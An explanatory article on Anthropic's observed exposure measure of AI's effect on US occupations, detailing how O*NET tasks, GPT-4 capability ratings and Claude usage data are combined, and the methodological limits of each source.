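# Anthropic's observed exposure measure: how it combines AI capability ratings with Claude usage data

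## What observed exposure measures and what it is built from

Observed exposure is a score from 0 to 1 for how much people already use artificial intelligence to do the work of a given occupation in the United States. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at Anthropic, introduced it on 5 March 2026 in *Labor market impacts of AI*. They built the score partly from records of what people use Claude for. Claude is Anthropic's large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and can then write, summarise, answer questions and produce computer code.

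Observed exposure measures which of the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up "are actually seeing automated usage in professional settings". A task scores zero if no language model could help with it, however much of the working day it fills, or if people hardly ever bring it to Claude. Each remaining task scores higher when people hand it over to the model (automated use) than when they work through it with the model (augmentative use). An occupation's score is an average over all its tasks, giving more weight to tasks that take up more working time.

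### Occupations as bundles of tasks

The score builds on an approach that labour economists have used for more than twenty years. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) proposed setting job titles aside and taking a "machine's-eye" view of work. This view treats a job as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or passing on information, and asks which of them a computer could do. Computers at the time could take over a task if a programmer could write down the rules for it. Such tasks were called "routine", and they included much of the work of bookkeepers and telephone operators, which machines had already taken over. People kept the tasks whose rules nobody could spell out, and computers often made them more productive at those tasks, as when a better search tool improves a lawyer's legal research.

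A machine can therefore replace labour in one part of a job and raise the value of labour in another, so knowing which tasks it can do is not enough to predict what happens to the whole job. Counting how many people hold each job also misses much of the change. Autor and colleagues estimated that their model could explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and that task changes within occupations whose titles stayed the same accounted for almost half of this effect.

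Language models have since changed which tasks computers can do. In 2003 the three economists wrote that very few computer technologies solved novel problems or formed persuasive arguments, and they gave reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque as an example of a task beyond explicit rules. A language model doesn't need anyone to write down the rules first, so the old division into routine and nonroutine work is a poor guide to what it can do. Economists have had to rate tasks afresh, but they still list the tasks and go through them one at a time.

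To do this for a whole economy, researchers need a list, which in the United States they take from O\*NET, a database of occupations that the Department of Labor sponsors. O\*NET classifies occupations under 1,016 titles and collects data on 923 of them. (Massenkoff and McCrory refer to around 800 unique occupations.) It holds more than 19,000 task statements, usually a single sentence each, and is updated every quarter. The O\*NET OnLine entry for high-school teachers, *Secondary School Teachers, Except Special and Career/Technical Education*, has 32 task statements. One is "Assign and grade class work and homework", and another concerns rules of behaviour and keeping order among students.

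Those two lines match the example Massenkoff and McCrory use to explain exposure. AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so economists consider a teacher less exposed than someone who can do their entire job remotely.

The teachers' list also shows that the task is a rough unit. One entry combines preparing, administering and grading tests. A language model can draft the questions and mark many of the answers, but an adult still has to be in the room while the students write. A researcher who works with O\*NET tasks has to give the whole entry a single rating. The same 32 tasks also describe the work of about 1.1 million people, including teachers of art, mathematics and physical education, whose work is quite different.

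### What an exposure index is, and is not

An exposure index scores how much of an occupation's work a technology could affect or does affect. "Affect" here covers both helping workers and displacing them. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which supplies some of the ratings used in observed exposure, defines exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact, without distinguishing between the two. Suppose a language model halves the time a teacher spends on grading. The school might give each teacher another class and hire fewer teachers, or the teachers might spend the saved time on students who have fallen behind. The exposure is the same in both cases. The paper adds that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation, and that occupations in which AI tools could do nearly all of the work would be rare.

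In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) are more explicit that exposure does not measure displacement or adoption, and does not forecast wages. They are concerned that a technical choice in an index can decide whom a government regards as at risk, because the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and other international bodies use exposure frameworks to describe which workers AI may affect.

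Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, from an American research organisation, gives the usual reason for using such scores, which is that detailed data on how workers use AI do not exist and researchers need a stand-in. It describes the scores as conjecture rather than measurement, which is a little harsh on an index built partly from records of use. More detailed data have also begun to appear. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) ran a nationally representative survey that links workers' use of generative AI to detailed occupations and tasks. They found that exposure scores explain some of the variation in adoption, though far from all of it, and that in most of the occupations and tasks where AI is used, fewer than half of the workers use it. Two people with the same job title, and so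 the same exposure score, may therefore use AI very differently.

Mouchel and colleagues sort the existing indices into two families. Measures of theoretical capability rate whether an AI system could in principle greatly speed up a task. They can identify an occupation as exposed before anyone in it uses AI, but they may overstate its current exposure. Measures of observed usage track which tasks people bring to a particular AI product. These reflect real behaviour but miss work that people do with a rival model or a specialised tool. Mouchel and colleagues place Massenkoff and McCrory's measure in the second family, but it combines both approaches, since a task adds to the score only if it has both a capability rating and a record of use.

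Massenkoff and McCrory go beyond the neutral definition and present observed exposure as a measure of "AI displacement risk". They give automated use more weight because they think it predicts effects on jobs. This is plausible, since software that answers customers' questions with no employee involved is closer to replacing a customer service worker than software that helps the worker polish a reply. But it was still a hypothesis when they published, and they found no clear effect in their own first comparison of unemployment rates. A high level of automated Claude use in an occupation does not show that its jobs will disappear. News coverage conflated the two from the first day, as in the Axios headline *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector*.

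### The three data sources

O\*NET supplies the list of tasks in each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues supply β, their measure of the theoretical capability of language models. They rate each task by whether a model, alone or with added software, could at least halve the time it takes. The Anthropic Economic Index supplies the usage data. It is a recurring dataset that matches samples of Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks, and it shows what people use Claude for and whether, in Anthropic's words, they "collaborate with, or delegate to" it.

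Eloundou and colleagues rated O\*NET tasks, and Anthropic sorts conversations into O\*NET tasks, so Massenkoff and McCrory can compare capability ratings with Claude usage task by task. Neither source is enough on its own. If they used only capability ratings, a task that a model could speed up by itself would count in full even where the law or the need for a human check keeps people from using a model for it, and a task that would need added software would count half even if nobody has built that software. Usage records alone show where people have taken up Claude, but not how much further they could go.

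The capability ratings reflect language models as of early 2023, while the usage data come from August and November 2025. This gap matters because AI changes fast. Massenkoff and McCrory list updating the ratings among the improvements still to make.

The best-known result is the gap in computer and mathematical occupations, where theoretical capability is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory expect actual use to spread towards the theoretical limit as models improve and more people adopt them, and they want to track the economic changes by watching the gap narrow.

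Some of the gap, however, comes from how exposure is measured rather than from people holding back from AI. The lower figure covers only Claude, so a programmer who works all day with another company's model adds nothing to it. Augmentative use also counts at only half weight, so if people used Claude for every feasible task in these occupations, but mostly as a collaborator, the score would still fall well short of 94%. Claude's users are also not a cross-section of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, argue that scores built from one platform's conversations mix what AI can do for an occupation with how many of its members use the platform, a distortion they call platform selection.

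### Why build the measure before the effects appear

Massenkoff and McCrory open by noting that economists have a poor record of forecasting how new technology or changes in trade will affect jobs. A prominent study of offshoring, which used what was in effect an exposure index, identified about a quarter of American jobs as ones that employers could move abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate. The government's forecasts of growth by occupation have tended to be right about direction, but they have added little to a straight-line projection of past trends. The effects are not always clear even in hindsight. Studies of industrial robots reach opposite conclusions about employment, and economists still argue over how many jobs the United States lost to trade with China.

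Massenkoff and McCrory want the method in place "before meaningful effects have emerged", hoping it will identify disruption more reliably than an analysis after the fact. They don't explain their reasoning at length, but once unemployment has risen in certain occupations, a researcher can probably find some measure by which those occupations look exposed to AI. Scores that exist beforehand amount to a prediction that can turn out wrong. That prediction isn't fixed, because Massenkoff and McCrory plan to add new usage data in later versions, which may change an occupation's score. But the method and the scores for each task and occupation are public, so other researchers can check what has changed.

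Massenkoff and McCrory expect the measure to be most useful when the effects of AI are ambiguous. Unemployment jumped so sharply in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic that the cause was clear without refined statistics. If AI affected the labour market in the same way, an exposure score would add little. But they think its effects may be more like those of the internet or trade with China, building slowly while the business cycle and trade policy affect the same figures. Massenkoff told Axios that the "China shock" of the early 2000s shows how major disruptions can take years to appear clearly in the data.

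In such conditions the national unemployment rate is not much of a guide, so economists track workers in highly exposed occupations against workers in occupations with little or no exposure. A recession that affects both groups equally does not change the difference between them. If the exposed group then does worse, AI is a possible explanation, provided that nothing else affected that group in particular. The scores sort workers into the two groups, so inaccurate scores would put some workers in the wrong group and blur any difference. If AI raised unemployment equally among all workers, the comparison would not detect it, a limitation the authors accept.

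Massenkoff and McCrory intend to repeat their first analysis periodically, and they note that the method could include usage data from other sources and cover other countries. In the summer of 2026, McCrory repeated the unemployment comparison with newer official figures and reached the same conclusion, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026).

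## Rating which tasks a language model could speed up

A task can add to an occupation's observed exposure only if a language model could, in theory, speed it up. That judgement comes from Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI and one at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2023 they wrote a rubric for sorting O\*NET tasks, which human raters and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 then applied. The raters read descriptions of the work and estimated how much time a model would save, without testing a model on the tasks or timing workers with and without one.

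### The rubric

The rubric describes a worker of average skill who has a laptop, any software the task mentions, and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model reads and writes text, can take in at most 2,000 words of background, and lacks facts from the past year unless the worker supplies them. The rater decides whether this worker could finish the task in half the usual time or less at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

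If the model alone would be enough, the task is "directly exposed" (class E1). Examples are translating a text and summarising a medium-length document. A task is E2 if the model alone falls short but the rater can easily imagine software built on it that would halve the time. One of the rubric's examples is a program that takes a teacher's grading criteria and students' essays and gives each essay a letter grade. Everything else, including work that requires a lot of in-person contact, is E0 (no exposure). Raters also had a fourth label, E3, for tasks that a model could speed up if it could handle images, but the analysis merges this with E2.

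Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They wanted a figure that raters could easily interpret, and they set it high because they guessed real savings would fall short of the raters' estimates. When they tried the rubric themselves, a task usually passed if a model could do its core part or nearly all of it.

The classes give three scores, which differ only in the weight of tasks that need added software. The third is written ζ in the paper but γ in later work, including *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026).

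| Score | Credit if the model alone is enough | Credit if it needs added software | Average task, human ratings | Average task, GPT-4 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| β | 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| γ | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

β gives half credit to tasks that need added software because building and installing that software would take extra investment. According to the human ratings, 3% of American workers have more than half their tasks exposed if those tasks get no credit, and up to 49% do if they get full credit. The paper's best-known estimate, 19%, uses β.

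### Who rated the tasks, and how far they agreed

The human raters mainly rated O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", short descriptions that several occupations can share, and rated only some of the tasks directly. The four researchers labelled the activities that clearly needed strength or manual skill. Annotators who had reviewed the output of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for OpenAI labelled the rest. These annotators knew the models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and the researchers accept that good ratings would need people who do the jobs or know them in depth.

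The raters also mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a counter and an online merchant who confirms orders by e-mail. A language model is much more useful to the merchant. The researchers collected extra labels for tasks where the ratings differed significantly.

GPT-4 rated all 19,265 combinations of task and occupation. The researchers had adjusted its instructions to bring its ratings closer to a sample of their own, which explains some of its agreement with the human raters.

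GPT-4 and the human raters gave the same answer 80.8% of the time on whether a model alone could speed up a task. But both said yes for only about 15% of tasks, and two raters who each picked that many at random would agree nearly as often, about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of answers is only 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, so GPT-4 and the human raters agreed much less on which tasks a model could speed up by itself than on how many.

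They did much better on the broader question of whether a model could help at all, with or without added software. They agreed 82.1% of the time, compared with roughly 50% expected by chance, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.65. Observed exposure relies on this broader distinction, since a task passes its feasibility test with a β of either 0.5 or 1.

Observed exposure appears to use GPT-4's ratings rather than the human ones. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports that about 44% of tasks fail the feasibility test, which matches GPT-4's figure, whereas the human raters found 53% of tasks unexposed. The choice of ratings matters because GPT-4's answers depended on the wording of its instructions. A slightly different version of the rubric lowered the average occupation's β from 0.33 to 0.26.

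### What the ratings found

Eloundou and colleagues estimate that about 80% of American workers are in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks are exposed. Exposure tends to rise with pay, and it is higher in occupations that rely on writing and programming and lower in those that rely on science and critical thinking. About a third of workers in jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree have more than half their tasks exposed, but hardly any jobs that need little or no preparation do. In 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics, neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks.

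Some results look odd. Barbers, for example, come out as fairly exposed because the analysis doesn't weight tasks by their importance to the job, so a barbershop's paperwork can count as much as cutting hair. Massenkoff and McCrory avoid this problem by weighting tasks by the time they take.

The paper does not predict whether or when people would adopt language models. It also warns that the models may perform differently in practice than in theory, especially on complex or specialised tasks.

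Claude's usage data provide a partial check on these ratings. Massenkoff and McCrory found that 68% of Claude usage falls on tasks with a β of 1, although GPT-4 gave only 14% of tasks that rating. Tasks with a β of 0 account for just 3% of usage. The ratings are therefore a good guide to the kind of work people bring to a language model. But the usage data don't show that a model can halve the time a task takes, or that the many highly rated tasks with little or no usage are rated correctly.

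### A high rating with no usage: drug refills

The O\*NET task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" has a β of 1, which means a language model should be able to halve the time the task takes without added software. Massenkoff and McCrory had never observed Claude doing this task but still consider the rating correct.

Much of the work in handling a refill consists of reading the request, comparing it with the patient's record and writing to the pharmacy, and a language model can help with all of that. But a clinician has to take responsibility for authorising the refill. The rubric's worked examples include a similar case, an allergist prescribing medication, and put it in E2 because a human still has to make the final decision. By that reasoning the refill task should have a β of 0.5. One could reply that a refill involves less judgement because it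 only continues a treatment somebody has already chosen. Eloundou and colleagues report that people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating this kind of task, where a rule or norm calls for human oversight.

Rating this task 0.5 or 1 makes no difference to its observed exposure. It passes the feasibility test either way, but scores zero because it doesn't appear in Claude's traffic.

Anthropic says usage may fall short of theoretical capability because the models aren't good enough, the law restricts their use, the task needs particular software, or a person has to check the result. All four reasons are plausible for drug refills. For example, a clinic may not allow staff to paste patient records into a chatbot, and a model that cannot access the records system saves little time.

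If the law or missing software keeps people from using the model for a task, the rating may be right and usage may catch up. Because the rubric requires equal quality, the rating was too high if the model makes too many mistakes, or if checking its output takes so long that the worker no longer saves half the time. The usage data can't distinguish between these cases because it doesn't record why people don't bring a task to Claude.

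### What the 94% and 90% figures count

The theoretical capability figures, 94% for computer and mathematical occupations and 90% for office and administrative ones, also come from β. Massenkoff and McCrory average the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time they take, and then average the occupations in each category, weighted by employment. They describe the result as the share of job tasks that language models could theoretically perform. It is unclear from this description whether a task with a β of 0.5 counts as half a task or a whole one.

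Other published scores strongly suggest that a half-credit task counts as a whole one. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) lists average exposure scores that clearly include half credits, since information security analysts have 12 tasks and a score of 0.625, which makes 7.5 tasks. It also lists secretaries and administrative assistants at 0.625 and procurement clerks at 0.605. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) lists customer service representatives at 56.8%. All of these except the security analysts are office and administrative occupations, and secretaries and customer service representatives are two of the largest. It is hard to see how office and administrative occupations could average 90% if half credits applied, even allowing for the different weights.

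Counting every feasible task in full avoids this problem. If 8 of a secretary's 32 tasks had a β of 1 and the other 24 had 0.5, the score with half credits would be 0.625, even though all 32 tasks would be feasible. Theoretical capability with half credits would also fail as an upper limit on observed exposure, because customer service representatives have an observed exposure of about 70% but a half-credit score of 56.8%.

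The 94% therefore most likely means that workers in these occupations spend 94% of their time on tasks where raters thought a model could halve the time needed, either alone or with software that someone might build. It doesn't mean that AI could do 94% of the work. Fortune (2026) described the theoretical figures as the area of "what's possible" and reported that Claude covers 33% "of those tasks", but the 33% is a share of all tasks in the category, including those that raters considered infeasible.

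Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that using values of 0, 0.5 and 1 for β is a judgement call. They report that occupations keep almost the same ranking in observed exposure under many different choices of this kind. This supports comparisons between occupations, but the percentages could change even if the ranking doesn't, and so could the widely quoted gap between 94% and 33%.

### Ratings from early 2023

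In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers and policymakers have kept using the 2023 ratings without the limitations published with them. The four researchers work at Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company. They describe the ratings as a snapshot of what one model could do at one moment, and they doubt that judging tasks separately can capture work that depends on trust, relationships or knowledge that people can't easily put into words.

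Massenkoff and McCrory accept that the ratings could be updated, but it isn't obvious in which direction an update would move the scores.

The ratings are probably too low now, because current models can take in far more than 2,000 words and can search the web, so they no longer need added software for some of the work the rubric put in E2. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of tasks, reused much of the rubric's wording to choose its tasks but raised the 2,000-word limit to 128,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words.

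Tests of models on real work also show rapid progress. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects that AI agents complete to an acceptable standard. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

This progress matters to observed exposure only for tasks rated zero, because ratings of 0.5 and 1 both pass the feasibility test. A task that seemed out of reach in early 2023 still gets zero observed exposure, however often people now use Claude for it. Such tasks account for 3% of usage, which suggests that some of the zero ratings are wrong but doesn't prove it, since someone can talk to Claude about a task without finishing it any faster.

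Other ratings may still be too high. For E2, raters only had to imagine suitable software, and some of it may never exist or may not work well enough. Mouchel and colleagues say that the 48% exposure for general pediatricians, for example, may be overstated.

Newer models still produce very different ratings when they apply the same rubric. Lund and colleagues cite a replication by Yin and colleagues with ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, in which average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. If the scores depended only on what AI can do, three models of about the same generation should have produced much closer results. The scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

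### Rating the tasks again from evidence

In May 2026, Mouchel and colleagues tried to make the ratings depend less on a model's existing assumptions about AI. For each of 18,796 combinations of task and occupation, their system searched more than 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026 and about 19,000 research abstracts. It passed up to six relevant extracts to a language model, along with O\*NET survey data on the occupation, such as how often the job requires face-to-face discussion. The model had to break the task into smaller steps, rate them and explain its overall rating. The researchers did this with Gemma, Qwen and Ministral, three models that anyone can download and inspect.

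Mouchel and colleagues kept the classes and the 50% threshold but updated the imagined AI system to one that can browse the web and use ordinary office software, so fewer tasks needed added software. Yet the models also rated many more tasks as "no exposure" than GPT-4 had in 2023. The researchers attribute this to the evidence and the workplace data, which made the models less likely to predict that AI would save time.

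The table compares the resulting scores, in per cent, for some of the occupations where Claude use is highest. Tasks that need added software get half credit in every score.

| Occupation | Eloundou and colleagues | Gemma | Qwen | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 95.0 | 88.3 | 78.1 | 88.7 |
| Data entry keyers | 89.3 | 51.5 | 39.4 | 48.5 |
| Software quality assurance analysts and testers | 87.7 | 73.7 | 65.8 | 79.2 |
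| Customer service representatives | 56.8 | 50.0 | 53.9 | 87.9 |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 52.5 | 78.6 | 75.4 | 83.5 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 46.2 | 67.3 | 71.2 | 76.9 |

Part of the difference arises because the new scores give more weight to tasks that workers report doing more often. But the changes are too uneven to justify a general correction up or down. Market research and financial analysts score much higher than before, while data entry keyers lose around 40 percentage points or more. The data entry result is questionable, since Massenkoff and McCrory see a lot of automated Claude use for that job's main task. The three models' scores for customer service also differ widely, even though they are based on the same evidence.

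The new method is more consistent. Changing a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary altered more than 20% of the labels without the evidence, but less than 1.6% with the evidence and the reasoning steps. Consistent ratings can still be wrong, so the researchers also asked five people which label they preferred in 200 cases where the evidence had changed it. The majority chose the evidence-based label in 70.1% of cases. The five saw the labels in random order, but all were authors or members of the research group, and they agreed with one another only moderately.

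The evidence-based scores also have slightly higher correlations with observed exposure, by 3.5% to 9.2%, than scores from the same models without evidence. Observed exposure incorporates the 2023 ratings, so it is not an independent benchmark. This should favour scores that resemble those ratings, but the evidence-based scores resemble them slightly less than the scores without evidence do.

The evidence is weak in places. For about 40% of occupations, mostly in physical work that AI news seldom covers, the search found nothing relevant to any task. The models had to rate those tasks using the survey data and their own judgement. A news report that a company has introduced an AI tool is also weaker evidence than a measurement of how much time the tool saves.

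In November 2026, Mouchel and colleagues repeated the exercise with seven models and qualified their own case. Adding evidence and workplace data mainly changed the level of exposure and barely improved the ranking of tasks. The results differed most from the 2023 ratings on tasks that need added software. In their view, how much credit to give those tasks is a choice that data cannot settle. Their index, adjusted to fit Claude usage, gave a lower count of exposed workers than the 2023 ratings when these tasks received half credit, and a higher count when they received none.

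## Recording which tasks people use Claude for

The usage data in observed exposure come from the Anthropic Economic Index, which samples Claude's traffic and counts usage for each O\*NET task. Claude classifies the chats, and Anthropic's researchers see totals rather than individual chats. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) describe most of the method in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the study behind the first Index report.

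### The samples

Massenkoff and McCrory use datasets from August and November 2025. Each contains a million conversations from the Claude app and a million records of API traffic, the requests that other software sends to Claude. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled the August conversations from 4 to 11 August, excluding any that Anthropic's systems had flagged as possible safety violations. The API records came from customers who account for about half of all API usage. For the next report of the same name, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) took both November samples from 13 to 20 November.

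The August app sample covers Free and Pro accounts, and the November one adds the more expensive Max accounts. Neither seems to include the Team and Enterprise plans that companies buy for their staff, where most use is presumably for work.

Anthropic lists the August data under Claude Sonnet 4 and the November data under Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the same two models for classification. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a summary of the November findings, also describes that month's usage as predominantly Sonnet 4.5. Both samples predate the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and much of the growth of Claude Code and Cowork, products in which Claude works through long tasks with less supervision. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced the week-long samples with continuous sampling because chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI. The scores published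 in March 2026 don't reflect these later changes.

The app samples count conversations, not people, so someone who opens ten chats a day counts more than someone who opens one. This could have overstated programming's share of usage, since programmers may start a new chat for every bug. But when Handa and colleagues counted accounts instead, the distribution of usage across occupational categories was almost the same.

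### From a conversation to an O\*NET task

Suppose a phone company employee pastes in a complaint from a customer who paid the same bill twice, and asks Claude to draft a reply. If this conversation is in the sample, it goes through Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude without exposing individual users. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced the system in *Clio* (2024) and compared it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for but not who searched.

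Clio has Claude answer preset questions about each conversation, such as which task the assistant is performing. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from systems like Clio, describes how the standard version of Clio protects users. Claude leaves names and other identifying details out of its summaries. Clio then groups similar summaries into clusters and discards the small clusters. Another model checks the description of each remaining cluster for personal information.

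In the Index, the O\*NET tasks take the place of the clusters. A task drops out of the data if it has fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts, so a task that appears to have no usage may in fact have come up a few times. (Observed exposure also sets a minimum of its own.)

Handa and colleagues first had a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judge whether each conversation might involve an occupational task, a standard that is easy to meet. They acknowledge that a request for a basic omelette recipe doesn't indicate culinary expertise, and that counting novices' questions may overstate the use of AI for some tasks.

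Claude then matches each conversation to a task. O\*NET's list is too long to show the model all at once, so Handa and colleagues arranged it as a tree, with 12 broad groups at the top, 474 narrower ones below them and 19,530 task statements at the bottom. To build the tree, they sorted the statements by similarity of meaning and had Claude propose and name the groups. For each conversation, Claude chooses a broad group, then a narrower group within it, and finally a single task. The phone company's complaint might pass through a group for business and customer service and end at a task about resolving billing problems. When people checked 150 of these choices, they found the final task acceptable in 86% of cases.

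Many conversations fit more than one task, but Claude has to choose the most relevant one. Handa and colleagues also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation, which gave similar results overall.

### Near-identical tasks

Having to choose one task for each conversation is a problem when O\*NET lists nearly the same work twice. Handa and colleagues give the example of two task statements they consider functionally very similar, one about diagnosing and resolving hardware, software and network problems and the other about initial debugging. A conversation about a crashing program could be assigned to either, and a small difference in wording may determine which.

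The Index data show how unstable these choices can be. O\*NET has two versions of a task about modifying software to correct errors. Between two of the reports that Appel and colleagues compared in September 2025, one version rose from 2.5% to 3.8% of conversations while the other fell from 4.8% to 2.7%. Their combined share fell from 7.3% to 6.5%, a much smaller change than in either version alone.

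For this reason, Massenkoff and McCrory split the counts between tasks whose meanings are very close. For example, 200 conversations might concern a duty that O\*NET words slightly differently for two occupations, and Claude might assign all 200 to the first version. The second occupation would then appear not to use AI for this duty. Splitting the count gives each version 100 conversations, but it also means the second occupation is counted as using Claude for the duty even if nobody in it does. Conversations rarely reveal the user's occupation, so an even split is a reasonable guess.

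### Work, coursework and personal use

Matching a conversation to an occupation's task doesn't mean that someone in that occupation wrote it. A person planning their own meals may be doing a task that O\*NET lists for dietitians, and a person planning a holiday may be doing one it lists for travel agents. Handa and colleagues found that most conversations unrelated to work could still be matched to an occupational task.

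Observed exposure is meant to capture professional use, so it must distinguish these cases. Starting with the November data, Anthropic used Claude to classify each conversation as work, coursework or personal. Appel and colleagues report that 46% of app conversations in November were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% personal. Claude labelled 64% of requests for help developing software as work, but only 17% of those about managing everyday life.

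The label matters a lot for teachers. Educational tasks made up about 15% of app use in November, second only to computing, and much of this was help with coursework. If these conversations counted in full, students doing homework with Claude would make teaching look more exposed.

The mix also changes quickly. By February 2026, coursework had fallen to 12% of app conversations and personal use had risen to 42%, according to Anthropic's March report (2026). Part of the fall in coursework came from school holidays, and new sign-ups brought in more casual users. A measure that ignored purpose could therefore change with the school calendar, even if nobody's work had changed.

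### Automated and augmentative use

Claude also labels how the person and the model divide the work. Handa and colleagues defined five patterns, two of which count as automated use and three as augmentative.

| Pattern | What the person does | Example | Type of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over the whole task with minimal interaction | Has Claude format a technical document | Automated |
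| Feedback loop | Mainly reports back what happened when they tried the result | Pastes in each new error message from a program | Automated |
| Task iteration | Refines the output together with Claude | Asks for concrete metrics in a draft marketing strategy | Augmentative |
| Learning | Seeks knowledge or an explanation | Asks how neural networks work | Augmentative |
| Validation | Has Claude check their own work | Asks whether a database query is correct | Augmentative |

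Claude picks the pattern that appears most often in the conversation, or none if it can't tell. In the phone company example, the conversation is directive if the employee copies the first draft and leaves. It is task iteration if they ask for a warmer tone and then a shorter second paragraph.

The feedback loop counts as automation because Claude does the work of fixing the problem. The person can send many messages, but these mostly carry information from outside the chat, such as the latest error.

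Automation in this sense also differs from giving the model a lot of freedom. Appel and colleagues point out that a request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated but leaves Claude few decisions to make.

In a check of 150 conversations, human raters agreed with the chosen pattern 90.7% of the time. Some patterns are still hard to tell apart. In June 2026, Anthropic's example of a feedback loop was a request to edit an email followed by a request to make it more casual. Under the original definitions, this looks more like task iteration because the person is refining the text.

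The choice of classifier also affects the results. In the August app data, Sonnet 4 labelled 49% of conversations as automated, while the older Sonnet 3.7 labelled 45%. By November, when Sonnet 4.5 was the classifier, the automated share had fallen to 45% and augmentative use had risen to 52%. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier chats, may have encouraged people to collaborate more with Claude. But changing the classifier moved the August figure by the same four percentage points, so the fall is weak evidence of a change in behaviour.

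A more basic limitation is that Claude can only label what happens inside the chat. If someone requests a report in a single message and then rewrites it on their own, Claude still labels the exchange as automation. Handa and colleagues therefore think the true share of augmentative use may be higher than they measured.

### Why API traffic counts as a sign of automation

In the app, a person types a request and reads the answer. Through the API, a company's software sends the request and receives the answer, and can do so thousands of times a day without anyone watching. The Index covers only software that connects to Anthropic directly, so it leaves out customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

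The two kinds of traffic differed considerably in November 2025, as the figures from Appel and colleagues show.

| Share of records | Claude app | API |
|---|---|---|
| For work | 46% | 74% |
| Directive | 32% | 64% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
| Educational tasks | 16% | 4% |
| Successful, in Claude's own judgement | 67% | 49% |

In August, 77% of API records showed automated use and 12% augmentative use. Appel and colleagues say this makes sense because businesses using the API supply the context, Claude carries out the task, and the output goes straight to customers or into another system.

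The phone company's employee, for example, still decides whether to send Claude's draft, but a customer who reports the double payment on a help page connected to Claude may get an answer with no employee involved. Anthropic reports that automated support for payment and billing problems is common in the API data, which contributed to the higher observed exposure of customer service representatives. It expects that jobs may be closer to changing when their tasks move from the app to the API.

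Some of the automation in the API data may come from the way Anthropic records it. Nothing links an API request to earlier ones, so Claude has to classify each request-response pair separately. If a person has a long conversation with Claude through another company's app, the Index may record it as a series of isolated exchanges, each of which can look like a completed instruction. The data also don't show whether an employee reviews an answer before the customer sees it, or whether the company ever employed people to answer such questions.

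Claude Code also complicates the counts because it splits a programming job into many smaller API requests, which the Index labels as distinct tasks. By February 2026 it made up a large share of the sampled API traffic, and the automated share of that traffic had dropped sharply. API use is still a sensible indicator of automation, but its strength depends on what customers are building at the time.

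### How usage compares with the ratings

Massenkoff and McCrory compare Claude usage with β using the four Index reports published from February 2025 to January 2026, whose data go back to December 2024. The scores use only the August and November samples.

The table compares these results with the share of all O\*NET tasks that GPT-4 gave each rating. If people brought tasks to Claude regardless of rating, the two columns would be about the same.

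| Rating (β) | Share of O\*NET tasks | Share of Claude usage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (model alone is enough) | 14% | 68% |
| 0.5 (needs added software) | 42% | 29% |
| 0 (not feasible) | 44% | 3% |

Some of the 29% may reflect web search, which Anthropic added to Claude in March 2025. By August, the share of conversations matched to a task about searching databases and other sources had grown from 0.03% to 0.49%.

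The match is less impressive than it looks, because the method itself partly produces a low figure for β = 0. Claude classifies each conversation by the task the assistant performs, and an assistant that mostly produces text can't perform physical work. For physical therapists, Handa and colleagues found Claude use in research and patient education but not in hands-on treatment. A conversation about a sore knee will therefore tend to count towards a task that involves giving information, which is the sort of task the raters considered feasible.

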